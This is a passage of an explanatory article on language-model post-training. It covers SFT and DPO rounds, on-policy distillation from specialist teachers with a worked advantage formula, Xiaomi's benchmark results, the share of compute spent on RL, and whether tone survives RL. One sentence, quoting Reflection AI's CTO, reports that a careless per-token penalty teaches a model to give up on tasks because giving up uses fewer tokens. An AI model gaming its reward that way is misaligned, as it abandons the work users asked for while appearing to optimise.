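Llama 3's repeated rounds of SFT and DPO make it hard to separate SFT from preference training. Suppose the model writes ten refund emails and the reward model picks a polite one that leaves the order number blank. SFT on that email trains the model towards the reward model's preference, even though it uses the usual loss for demonstrations. From the second round onwards, SFT also built on models that had already been through DPO.

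Some of the SFT data for MiMo-V2-Flash and Beam also came from models further along in training. Xiaomi used specialist models to generate the answers to millions of prompts, including general conversation, for MiMo-V2-Flash's SFT set. SFT can therefore pass an ability that one model gained from reinforcement learning on to the next model.

Some developers use SFT to combine specialist models into one. According to Lambert and Timbers, DeepSeek trained six specialists with reinforcement learning for its V3.2 model, combined them with SFT, and then ran reinforcement learning again. For MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft started from a mid-trained model, trained three specialists with reinforcement learning, and then fine-tuned a model on the specialists' reasoning. Lambert and Timbers list no other SFT for MAI-Thinking-1.

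The preference stage has changed too. In Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, Timbers observes that DPO has disappeared from most leading recipes, although Olmo 3 still uses it. Developers now tend to include preferences in the reward for reinforcement learning. For instance, Xiaomi had a language model score answers for helpfulness and safety against written criteria. Timbers also thinks the main purpose of SFT has shifted from making a model useful in general to preparing it for reinforcement learning.

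The older order is still used. Lambert and Timbers describe Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, as going through SFT on text and then reinforcement learning on text and images. The number of training rounds seems to depend partly on how the developer is organised. Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, says in the Interconnects discussion that the model's simple recipe partly reflected how much work a small institute could coordinate.

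### On-policy distillation

Xiaomi trained specialists because improving one skill often made another worse. Training specialists also lets a company assign each one to a different team. But users want a single assistant, so developers then have to combine the specialists' abilities in one model.

They could have the specialists write answers and use them for SFT, as DeepSeek did for V3.2. Xiaomi instead used on-policy distillation, in which the final model, called the student, writes the answers itself. For each prompt, the developers choose a specialist as the teacher, such as the mathematics model for a maths problem. The teacher reads the student's answer and gives a probability for every token in it. The advantage of each token is

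A_t = log(π_teacher(y_t) / π(y_t)) + α × A_reward

where π_teacher(y_t) and π(y_t) are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for the token, given the prompt and the student's answer so far. A_reward is an ordinary advantage from reinforcement learning, such as GRPO's, and α sets its weight. If the student gave a token a probability of 20% and the teacher gives it 60%, the first part is 1.1, so training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it 2%, the first part is −2.3, and training makes the token less likely.

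The first part averages −KL(π ‖ π_teacher) over tokens that the student writes, so it pulls the student towards the teacher and averages zero when the two agree. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) describes the method as a one-line change to GRPO, because only the advantage is different. GRPO usually gives every token in an answer the same advantage, whereas a teacher can assign high probability to the first ten lines of a solution and low probability to the eleventh.

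Unlike SFT, this directly penalizes the student's own mistakes and trains it to continue from them. Suppose the student puts chicken on the vegetarian menu, having given the word "chicken" a probability of 10%. A good teacher might give that word 0.1%, which makes its advantage −4.6. If the student then writes a shopping list, the teacher can also score how well it continues from the faulty menu.

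In on-policy distillation, the teacher can only score what the student writes. If the teacher suggests a museum half the time and a friend's house the other half, but the student always suggests a museum, distillation will never produce an example that suggests a friend's house. With SFT on the teacher's answers, about half the examples would. This is another form of the cold-start problem and a good reason to keep SFT before distillation.

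Developers compare the two models' probabilities in different ways. Xiaomi compared them only for the token the student wrote. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4's developers used more than ten teachers and compared probabilities over the whole vocabulary. *Micius-Flash* (2026) describes a model with four teachers. Its developers compared probabilities for the teacher's 32 most likely tokens and grouped the rest together. They also reversed the direction of the KL divergence so that the teacher's probabilities set the weights, as in SFT on a teacher's answers. The method is still on-policy because the student writes the text.

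The table shows some of Xiaomi's results. The last two tests come from Arena-Hard, in which a language model judges answers to users' requests.

| Test | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| Repairing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| Web research (BrowseComp) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
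| Difficult requests (Arena-Hard) | 50.0 | 50.0 | 54.1 |
| Creative writing (Arena-Hard) | 90.1 | 90.1 | 86.2 |

In mathematics and programming, the student matched or slightly passed its best teacher. This was possible because Xiaomi combined the teachers' scores with ordinary rewards, and the other teachers may also have helped. In web research, the student gained less than a third of the possible improvement. For both Arena-Hard tests, the best teacher was the student itself before distillation, not one of the specialists. Its answers to difficult requests still improved after distillation, but its creative writing got worse.

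### How much computing reinforcement learning now uses

The balance between pre-training and later training has changed greatly since InstructGPT. Lambert compares the two in GPU-hours (one graphics processor running for one hour).

| Model | Pre-training | Reinforcement learning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 2.66 million | 0.14 million | about 5% |
| Beam (October 2026) | under 4.1 million | about 7.1 million | over 170% |

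Beam's own report supports these figures. Reflection AI pre-trained the model on 6,144 processors in under four weeks, then ran reinforcement learning on about 10,500 processors of the same type for four weeks, during which the model made more than 100 million attempts at tasks. Lambert cautions that GPU-hours overstate the computation in reinforcement learning because the processors spend much of their time generating text, which uses less of their capacity.

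Not every developer devotes this much to the later stages. Pre-training and mid-training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think took about 47 days, while SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning together took about nine. But Lambert also cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that pre-training fell from 67% of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined computing in early 2024 to 7% in late 2026, while post-training rose from 5% to 55%.

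SFT is therefore a small part of the work on a model like Beam, but too much of it can still limit what reinforcement learning achieves.

### Whether tone and turn-taking survive

Developers often use SFT to set an assistant's manner, including its tone, answer length and when it stops to let the user speak. Weeks of reinforcement learning could change all of these. The best test would be to fine-tune two copies of a model on the same answers in different tones, put both through the same long reinforcement learning run, and see whether they still sounded different. The evidence from Beam, MiMo-V2-Flash and R1 is much less direct and doesn't settle the question.

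Turn-taking probably survives reinforcement learning because the rewards depend on it. In Beam's reinforcement learning, an attempt that used up its token limit got no reward for correctness, so a model that no longer ended its turns would have scored badly. A badly formed tool call could also make an attempt fail. Reinforcement learning therefore keeps training these behaviors, even if SFT taught them first.

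The length of answers is more likely to change. Beam's reward included a penalty for each token, which favoured the shorter of two correct answers whatever the demonstrations had looked like. Ioannis Antonoglou, Reflection AI's chief technology officer, told Marshall (2026), in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*, that a carelessly applied penalty teaches the model to give up on the task, because giving up takes fewer tokens than solving it.

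Tone is harder to predict. A program that checks a maths answer gives the same reward to a friendly solution and a curt one. The tone learned in SFT could survive because the reward doesn't penalize it, or it could drift because training for correct answers changes parameters that also affect tone.

Some results suggest that habits can survive training on something else. R1's scores for instruction following and general requests did not fall during its first round of reinforcement learning, which covered only reasoning, but that round was short by current standards. Beam is a better test of longer training. For about a quarter of its four-week run, the developers trained it only on mathematics, science and competitive programming, and its software engineering scores held steady. However, those scores measure problem solving rather than conversational habits, and the model had practised software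 engineering earlier in the run.

Other results show that reinforcement learning can change how a model writes. Over Beam's run, the average loss on final-answer tokens fell from 0.25 to 0.06, so the typical probability of a token rose from about 78% to 94%. Reasoning tokens became slightly less predictable. More predictable answers could mean a more rigid style, but the developers also changed the task mixture five times, and the final answer to a maths problem may be little more than a number.

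The question may matter less when developers train several experts. Beam's four-week run trained only the expert in agent tasks. Reflection AI trained a separate alignment expert, partly on multi-turn conversations, and then combined the two. The final model could therefore learn how to refuse a harmful request from an expert that had never been through the four-week run.

Developers can also use an earlier copy of the student as one of its teachers. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* reports that Xiaomi did this for a later model, MiMo-V2.5, to limit drift on prompts where the other teachers would push the student toward unfamiliar outputs. The first part of the advantage is zero while the copy and the student agree, then pushes the student back toward the copy as the student changes. A frozen SFT model used this way works much like the reference model in InstructGPT, and a developer could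 apply it only to prompts where tone matters. One reason to try this is that MiMo-V2-Flash's creative writing score fell from 90.1 to 86.2, and none of its specialists wrote better than the student did before distillation.
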